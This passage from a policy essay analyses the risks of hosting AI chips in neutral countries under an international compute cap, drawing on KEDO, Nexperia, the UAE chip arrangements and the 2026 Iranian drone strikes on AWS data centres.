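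They would also have to limit the immunity so that it protects the site from the host's police but still lets inspectors in. Estonia may encrypt whatever it likes, and nobody else may look inside. If the United States had those rights at a site in a neutral country, it could run a forbidden training job there, and neither the host nor an inspector could lawfully enter to check.

### The Saudi draft

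Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create three types of hub for foreign computing. A guest country would be the sole operator of a "private" hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's data embassies as private data centres that host a foreign entity's data, applications, infrastructure and services under foreign law.

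The draft's terms "infrastructure" and "services" would presumably cover AI chips and the computing done on them, so the draft is a better starting point than the Estonian text. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), which is a blog post and not a strong source.

The law might not prevent a seizure, because applying foreign law to the data inside a building doesn't by itself stop the host from taking the building. A domestic law is also weaker than a treaty, because the government that issued it can repeal it. Nor would the law restrain what Saudi Arabia does with chips it buys for itself. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia had agreed to ship 18,000 advanced chips to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the first of several hundred thousand planned over five years. The Saudi state would both own and host those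 chips, so only the conditions of the sale could restrain it.

### The equipment North Korea kept at Kumho

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) lost everything it had on site in North Korea, despite having the kind of legal protection that looks strongest on paper. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded KEDO in 1995 to build two power reactors at Kumho, on the North Korean coast. North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for the reactors. KEDO's list of its agreements includes a 1996 protocol with North Korea on the organization's legal status, privileges and immunities.

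The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. KEDO stopped its fuel oil deliveries and then, at the end of 2003, suspended construction. North Korea barred the builders from taking their equipment home. Its foreign ministry said that nothing would leave Kumho "unless the U.S. pays a penalty", Fox News reported.

On 8 December 2005 North Korea announced that KEDO no longer existed, ordered its staff to leave within a month, and claimed the site and everything on it, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. KEDO replied that the assets were still its lawful property. North Korea justified the seizure legally as compensation for what it called an American breach of the original deal. Kerr reported in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* that North Korea had also ended the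 agreements governing KEDO's presence at Kumho. It had therefore removed the legal protection before it took the property.

In *The Unfinished Project* (Chang 2006), KEDO's board chairman recalls North Korean guards waving from the pier as the last workers sailed away on 8 January 2006. This surprisingly friendly evacuation is mildly reassuring for foreign engineers at a chip site, but North Korea had no use for the workers it let go, and a host that wanted to train a model would find the engineers useful.

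North Korea kept equipment and facilities worth about $44.5 million. South Korean sources later said North Korea had taken 190 vehicles and 93 cranes, excavators and other heavy machines, probably for military use, according to a newspaper report reposted in North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK appropriating KEDO equipment*. The sources suspected that North Korea used some of the equipment to prepare its 2009 nuclear test. South Korea's foreign ministry could not confirm the report.

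North Korea could not use the reactors. They were only about a third complete, and KEDO had never sent the key nuclear parts because North Korea first had to satisfy the IAEA's inspectors. Withholding those parts was the only protection at Kumho that worked. It would be hard to do the same at a chip site, because the site is useless to its owners without its essential parts. Whoever holds a working chip can use it, as with KEDO's trucks.

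Retaliation over the equipment consisted of little more than demands for payment. KEDO repeatedly demanded compensation, and North Korea responded by claiming $5.7 billion from KEDO, according to The Korea Times' *NK demands $5.7 bil. over failed energy project* (2011). In early 2012 KEDO was preparing another letter demanding $1.89 billion, The Korea Times (2012) reported. North Korea was already so isolated that its creditors had little left to withhold. South Korea, which had paid most of the project's cost, has since spent nearly 2 trillion won on interest, more than the 1.37 trillion it had borrowed, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. KEDO still exists on paper to settle its debts.

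### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The Netherlands is rich, law-abiding and dependent on trade, which makes it a much more typical candidate for hosting chips than North Korea. Yet in September 2025 it took control of Nexperia, a company headquartered in Nijmegen that the Chinese company Wingtech had owned since 2019. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household appliances.

The Dutch government feared that Nexperia's technology, money and production capacity would move to China, and that Europe would run short of chips in a crisis. On 30 September the economics ministry issued an order under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. An Amsterdam court also suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded its owner, Wingtech, and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent management. Wingtech still owned the shares, so this was arguably not an expropriation.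 The government used no soldiers, and Nexperia kept operating.

China retaliated quickly by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package and test many of its chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, including some in the United States. According to the Russian technology site CNews, China eased the restrictions and the Dutch ministry suspended its order in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

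The court's measures stayed in force, and the company split. In October 2025 the Chinese plants had stopped following orders from the headquarters in Nijmegen, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and stopped sending them more (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026)). Each side was left with the plants it could control in practice: the Dutch managers had the wafer factories in Germany and Britain, and Wingtech's allies had the packaging lines in Dongguan.

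Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. Part of the fall presumably reflects sales that Wingtech could no longer count as its own. The cut-off did great damage, but the Chinese plants began buying wafers from domestic suppliers and within a year were on the way to replacing what they had lost.

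The legal dispute over Nexperia continues. Wingtech has sued for 8 billion yuan in China, where a court has frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or pay up to €300 million, and Wingtech replied that the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors who might buy a stake. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed it (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

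Wingtech has also threatened a claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. A year after losing control, it had apparently not filed one.

The Dutch case should worry chip owners because a respectable host acted within its own law and for reasons that many of its allies shared. A government could give similar reasons for taking over an AI site, such as national security, bad management or a risk that the owner will move the hardware. China's retaliation was about as fast and painful as trade retaliation gets, but the Dutch order still lasted about seven weeks. In that time, a host training on 400,000 chips could have finished the 15-day run three times, not counting setup time.

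### What a seized site needs from abroad

Suppliers could stop sending spare parts, software updates and new chips, and call their engineers home, without waiting for a court ruling. The United States could enforce this by refusing export licences for replacement parts as well as whole machines, and its rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. Smuggling would weaken the embargo but probably not defeat it, because a large site needs so many parts.

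A supply cut-off would restrain a host state mainly by preventing it from replacing chips that break. Losing software updates would matter less, because a cluster can run on its existing drivers for years and has less need of security updates if the host has disconnected it from the internet. Beyond replacements, new chips matter only to a host that wants to expand.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training run 419 times over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Problems with the chips or their memory caused nearly three fifths of these interruptions.

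These figures give a range for how fast a cluster without supplies would shrink. In the mild case, every fault in a chip or its memory destroys that chip, and the site loses about 1.5% of its chips in 54 days and 10% in a year. This is already rather pessimistic, because many faulty chips work again after a restart. In the harsh case, every interruption, even one from a software bug, permanently disables a server with eight chips, and the site loses about 0.4% of its remaining chips a day, or three quarters of its original chips in a year. That is surely too high, since technicians can take good parts out of broken servers.

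The table applies both rates to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, with the same optimistic speed as before and no delay at the start.

| Chips seized | Run with no failures | Added in the mild case | Added in the harsh case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 15 days | Less than an hour | 10 hours |
| 200,000 | 29 days | 3 hours | Nearly 2 days |
| 100,000 | 58 days | Half a day | 8 days |
| 25,000 | 8 months | 8 days | 11 months |
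| 20,000 | 10 months | 12 days | The run never finishes |

Cutting off supplies can't stop a breakout at a large site. If every supplier in the world stopped deliveries on the first day, a host with 400,000 chips would finish training less than a day late, even if it lost eight chips to every fault. A delay before training begins hardly changes this, because idle chips break less often.

Withdrawing the staff and their software would hurt the host more. At Meta's fault rate, a run on 400,000 chips would suffer a fault about every eight minutes. If each fault stopped all the chips until someone restarted the job, the run would barely advance. Meta handled almost all of its interruptions automatically and needed serious manual work only three times, but a host that seized the chips without the recovery software would have to write its own. An operator could make its software harder to use after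 a seizure by encrypting it and keeping the keys abroad. This would delay most hosts far longer than it would delay the United States or China.

The cut-off becomes a serious punishment over a longer period. A host that seized chips to run models for its own economy would lose about a quarter of them in three years even in the mild case, while other countries bought faster ones. It might also lose access to other imports, as Wingtech's plants lost their supply of wafers. A government that depends on trade would weigh these losses seriously, unless it expected the forbidden model to make it too powerful for anyone to punish.

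Small sites are the exception. In the harsh case, the chips at a site with fewer than about 22,000 would wear out before they could complete the large run, however long the host waited. The true failure rate is probably much closer to the mild case, where the limit is below 2,000 chips. An embargo could therefore be more effective if the agreement had divided the chips among many hosts, as long as those hosts didn't pool the chips they seized.

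## Choosing host countries and defending the sites

Courts and suppliers act too slowly to stop a host country that has seized a large site, so the owners need a host that is unlikely to seize the chips and can keep others out. Few countries meet both conditions. The closest current example of a large stock of AI chips held abroad under terms set by another state is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), an American partner where Iranian drones hit two data centres in March 2026.

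### What a host needs

A country that held a large part of the world's AI chips would need at least five things:

- Every rival has to accept it. In 2026 the United States and Iran could not find a country that both trusted with Iran's uranium.
- It needs enough electricity, and data cables that leave by several routes, so that no single neighbour can cut the site off.
- Its government has to be stable enough to keep a promise for ten years or more.
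- It should have no strong AI programme, because the months it would spend assembling a team make up most of its breakout time.
- It should be far from any state that could overrun it, because an invader could bring its own engineers.

Distance from the owners matters less. A signal crosses 15,000 km of optical fibre in about 75 milliseconds, a delay that makes no difference to a training run inside one building. Brookings points out that services answering people in real time work better near their users, so owners might keep those in their own countries.

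The requirements for a host country conflict. A government too weak to use the chips may also be too weak to defend them. A country rich enough to power and guard a huge site usually wants its own AI. A country that both Washington and Beijing accept is probably allied with neither, so it lacks the best protection a small state can have, an alliance with a great power.

The two rivals could jointly guarantee the host's territory, but a similar guarantee failed to protect Belgium. Five great powers, including Prussia, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, but Germany, which Prussia had since united under its rule, invaded in 1914. Britain went to war in response, but German troops still held most of Belgium for four years, far longer than the weeks an army would need to hold a captured chip site.

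An off switch would make a weak host more acceptable. If the chips stopped working soon after an invasion and the invader needed months to bypass the switch, friendly countries would have those months to respond. Without a switch, the host would have to hold the site until the staff had destroyed the chips.

### Four candidates

The 400,000 H100-equivalents in the example would draw about 480 megawatts, or roughly 4.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. The table compares that with the supply in four countries. The UAE's figures are for 2025 and come from *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The figures for the other three countries are rounded and mostly a few years old, so they are good only for comparing sizes. The last two columns are judgements.

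| | Electricity used per year | Share 400,000 chips would take | Data centres today | Best argument for it | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Nearly 60 TWh | 7% | About 2 TWh a year | Long neutrality, reliable courts | Its engineers could use the chips |
| Singapore | Nearly 60 TWh | 7% | About 1.4 gigawatts of capacity | Good relations with both rivals | Little land or spare power |
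| Kazakhstan | About 120 TWh | 3.5% | Few | No large AI programme; experience with the fuel bank | It borders Russia and China |
| UAE | 173 TWh | 2.4% | About 3 TWh a year | Plenty of power and money | It has taken sides |

Switzerland, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the UAE could each in principle power 400,000 chips, though a site that size would use more electricity than all the UAE's data centres did in 2025. But four million chips would use about 70% as much electricity as Switzerland or Singapore now uses, a third as much as Kazakhstan and a quarter as much as the UAE.

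Switzerland is a less suitable host than it first appears because its universities can already train large AI models. In 2025 they released Apertus, a language model that took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A Swiss government that seized the chips would already have a team to use them, so it might need only a month or two to put them to use instead of six. China might also doubt its neutrality, since Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022.

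Hausenloy and colleagues gave Singapore as their example of a host for the shared laboratory. It has many submarine cables and a capable army, and plenty of engineers there work for foreign AI companies, so the laboratory might be able to hire a team quickly. But Singapore is a single city that imports nearly all its fuel, and it paused approvals of new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much land and power.

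Kazakhstan comes closest to being a host that could not use the chips it held. But during violent protests in January 2022, its government shut down the internet for days and called in troops from a Russian-led alliance. If chips had been stored there, their owners would have lost remote access, and any American-owned chips would have been in a country where Russian soldiers had just arrived.

The UAE has the most power of the possible hosts but is the least neutral. It also has experience training large models. In 2023, a state institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B with nearly four times the computation that MIRI's draft would allow.

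None of the four countries looks good enough to hold most of two rivals' chips on its own. Switzerland or Singapore would suit a small site that only checks other data centres' work. The 4,000 chips suggested earlier for that purpose need about 5 megawatts, and even a host with excellent engineers could do little with them.

### American chips in the Gulf

President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025 produced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The project is led by G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

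Very little of this exists yet. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. In October an executive at a state AI company said that this capacity was almost finished and that construction had never stopped during the war, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

The next table shows what a seizure might yield at each stage if the campus uses H100s that each draw about 1.2 kilowatts (Scher and Thiergart's figure) and run at the same optimistic speed as before. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real runs would probably be shorter.

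| | Power | H100s it could supply | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 170,000 | 35 days | Nearly finished |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 830,000 | 7 days | Under construction |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 4.2 million | 34 hours | Planned |

Press reports from May 2025 described a preliminary deal for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. The American export rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 contains no such division. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), instead lists who may receive advanced chips there without a licence:

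- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces

Everyone else still needs a licence, including Emirati state-owned companies that are not on the list. A company can apply to be added, and the US commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department announces otherwise. To keep it, they have to become American companies by then or apply again. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a company owned mostly by American investors. The deadline is much weaker than an expiring licence on the chips themselves, because it stops only new deliveries, and whatever G42 had already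 installed would presumably keep running.

The rule keeps the general American bans on dangerous uses and users, and an American export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to stop smuggling. The rule doesn't specify who guards the buildings, who may enter them or what happens to the chips if the two governments fall out, though private contracts may cover some of this. Washington decides who gets future deliveries, the companies presumably control their own machines, and the UAE controls the police, the army and the power grid.

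The host has little need to seize the chips, since its armed forces may buy the same ones. That arrangement is reasonable between partners but would make no sense under a cap.

Under this arrangement, the United States is supplying chips to a partner, not placing them in neutral custody. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and the rule refers approvingly to its "key role" in the American campaign against Iran. Hindustan Times reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran. China has no part in the arrangement and would probably count every chip on the campus as American.

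The terms also depend on who is in office. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Whatever the motive, one American administration loosened the rules with a document a few pages long, and the next could tighten them. Owners of chips in a neutral country would need a treaty that neither side could amend alone.

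### The drone strikes of March 2026

Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of the centres directly, both in the UAE, and that a nearby explosion had damaged the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and fire-fighting systems caused water damage in some places.

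AWS at first expected that restoring power and connections would take at least a day, as The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported. It took much longer. AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres with their own power and cooling, so that one zone can fail without stopping the others. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline.

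On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027. By then some services had been down for more than six months, with no date for their return.

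Several Emirati banks had outages in the first days. The National could not establish whether the damage at AWS caused them, but Reuters later cited a person familiar with the matter who said the damage had affected some banking, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS advised customers to move to other regions, and most did so before the losses became permanent.

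The damaged buildings were ordinary cloud data centres. There is no report of a hit on the new AI campus, but Iran has threatened it. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with what they said was a map of the Stargate UAE site, and Zanon mentions a new Iranian warning in October. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

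The kind of immunity Kazakhstan granted the fuel bank would have made no difference, because it binds only the host, and the UAE wasn't the attacker. Brookings also concludes that no agreement with a host can guarantee the chips' physical safety.

A neutral site might be a less attractive target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there; AWS declined to comment. A treaty could ban military work at a site and require it to be far from any foreign base. If the Bahrain site had also held Chinese chips, Iran would have had to consider Beijing's reaction. None of this would deter a government that wanted to hurt both owners.

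Under a cap, an attack that destroys chips is less dangerous than one that captures them, because nobody can use destroyed chips to train a new model. But destroying chips would make any hidden ones more valuable. The AI Futures Project expects that governments would fail to find about 1.5% of existing chips, or 6,000 out of 400,000. If an attack destroyed all the rest, whoever had hidden those 6,000 would own the largest cluster in the world, though the large run would still take them more than two and a half years.

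If a host seized a site, a government willing to attack could probably interrupt a forbidden run, unless the host had prepared its defences. In the strikes, Iran, a middling military power that was already under attack, used drones to put three well-known buildings out of action. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can be enough to take a large cluster offline.

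### Defences that would also protect a thief

The UAE is now preparing such defences. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the country will probably spread most of the campus across several locations instead of building it all on one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are considering putting some data centres underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The new plans also include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming and probably blast-resistant concrete. G42 told Reuters only that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

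These measures are expensive, and Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply outside the walls. Spreading the buildings out helps protect them against bombing but not against the host country, and it gives inspectors more places to watch.

A larger difficulty is that fortifying a site would also protect a host that seized it. MIRI's draft relies on military strikes as a last resort against a site that is breaking the rules, but a host that had seized a cluster inside a mountain, behind air defences the owners had helped to pay for, might finish its training run undisturbed. Owners therefore need a dependable off switch before they heavily fortify a site. Without one, it seems better to defend the site against drones and small raids but leave the transformers and cooling equipment where a major power could hit them.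 These defences would have stopped some of what Iran did in March but would not stop the United States or China, so either could also attack a host that had done nothing wrong.

### What the owners would ask for

Nobody has negotiated terms for AI chips in neutral custody, so we can only infer the owners' demands from the nearest cases. The owners would probably first ask to keep using the chips remotely. The 400,000 chips would have cost about $12.5 billion, and if they stay useful for four years, they lose about $8.6 million in value every day, whether or not they are running. The owners would want a guaranteed amount of computing, several independent cables and a promise that the host would not slow or censor the traffic.

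Users would also need somewhere else to run their work when the site failed. AWS's customers could move because Amazon had working data centres in other countries. If an agreement had put nearly all large clusters in one neutral country, there would be no spare capacity elsewhere, and a six-month outage would affect every hospital and company that used the chips. This is another reason to choose several host countries.

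Owners would also need confidentiality. Brookings warns that even friendly host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A treaty would have to suspend those powers at the site, as Luxembourg did for Estonia's servers. Owners would presumably want to encrypt their models and keep the keys at home, and American and Chinese owners would each want halls that the other's staff could not enter. But inspectors have to learn enough to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. The cryptographic checks that Harack and colleagues propose might satisfy both owners and inspectors. Until those checks work, each owner would have to give up some secrecy or leave its most valuable models at home.

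Promised compensation is hard to collect, as KEDO found in North Korea. Collecting it would be easier if the host had property within the owners' reach. The UAE has over $1 trillion invested in the United States, according to the Federal Register, which is about 80 times the price of the 400,000 chips. If the UAE seized the chips, Washington could freeze Emirati assets the same day. A poorer host could deposit a bond in a third country, though the owners would probably have to supply the money.

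The agreement would also have to settle who pays when an outsider does the damage. The host might have done everything it promised, and commercial insurers usually exclude war. A six-month outage like the one at AWS would cost about $1.6 billion in lost value if it affected 400,000 chips, not counting the owners' lost business. The simplest answer may be for the owner states to insure each other. They could also agree in advance that an owner may replace destroyed chips, so that neither side gains a lasting advantage from an attack.

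### How a right of return could reopen the way to breakout

Chip owners would probably insist on a right to have their chips returned, as Iran did for its uranium. The earlier estimate of about seven months from an owner's request to the end of a large run on 200,000 chips assumes the owner had no building ready for them.

Moving the chips is quick. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 200,000 chips would weigh about 3,250 tonnes, or about 30 loads for a large cargo aircraft. Preparing a building with enough power, cooling and cable takes longer. An owner that already had such a building ready might install everything in a month and finish the run 29 days later. The breakout would then take 59 days, and the owner would not have broken any rule for the first 30. Other governments would be reacting to a state collecting its property, rather than to expelled inspectors or troops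 at the gate.

An agreement could close part of this gap by covering empty data centres as well as chips. Each party would declare any building with a large unused power supply, and inspectors would ask what it was for. This requirement would be hard to enforce in a country that is constantly building data centres for other purposes.

Returning the chips in batches would help more. Suppose the host sends back 20,000 a month and the owner puts each batch to work at the start of the month. The large run would then end 118 days after the first batch began, or nearly five months after the request if the first installation took 30 days. The owner would have only 40,000 chips after two months, and the other parties could also stop the remaining shipments if the first chips disappeared from inspectors' view.

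Delay becomes less valuable as algorithms improve. At the historical rate, achieving the same ability after four years would take only 1/81 of the computation. An owner might then reasonably ask for its old chips back because they would be nearly worthless on the market, yet 200,000 of them could do in about nine hours what had once taken 29 days. A right of return that looked safe at signing would therefore need either regular review or a strict limit on research into better algorithms.

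Somebody also has to decide whether a request to withdraw chips is routine or the start of a breakout. If the host decides, a small country has to choose between breaking its word to one great power and helping to arm it against the other. An international body could decide instead, but the owner would then lose its right to withdraw the chips and could only request them.

A buyout avoids most of this. A departing owner would receive a price set in the treaty for its chips, and the host would destroy them or leave them to the remaining parties under inspection. Destruction is safer, because otherwise the remaining parties could gain chips by forcing an owner out. An owner that wanted only to protect its investment could accept the money, so insisting on the chips would alarm its rivals, though the owner might, like Iran, not trust anyone to pay.
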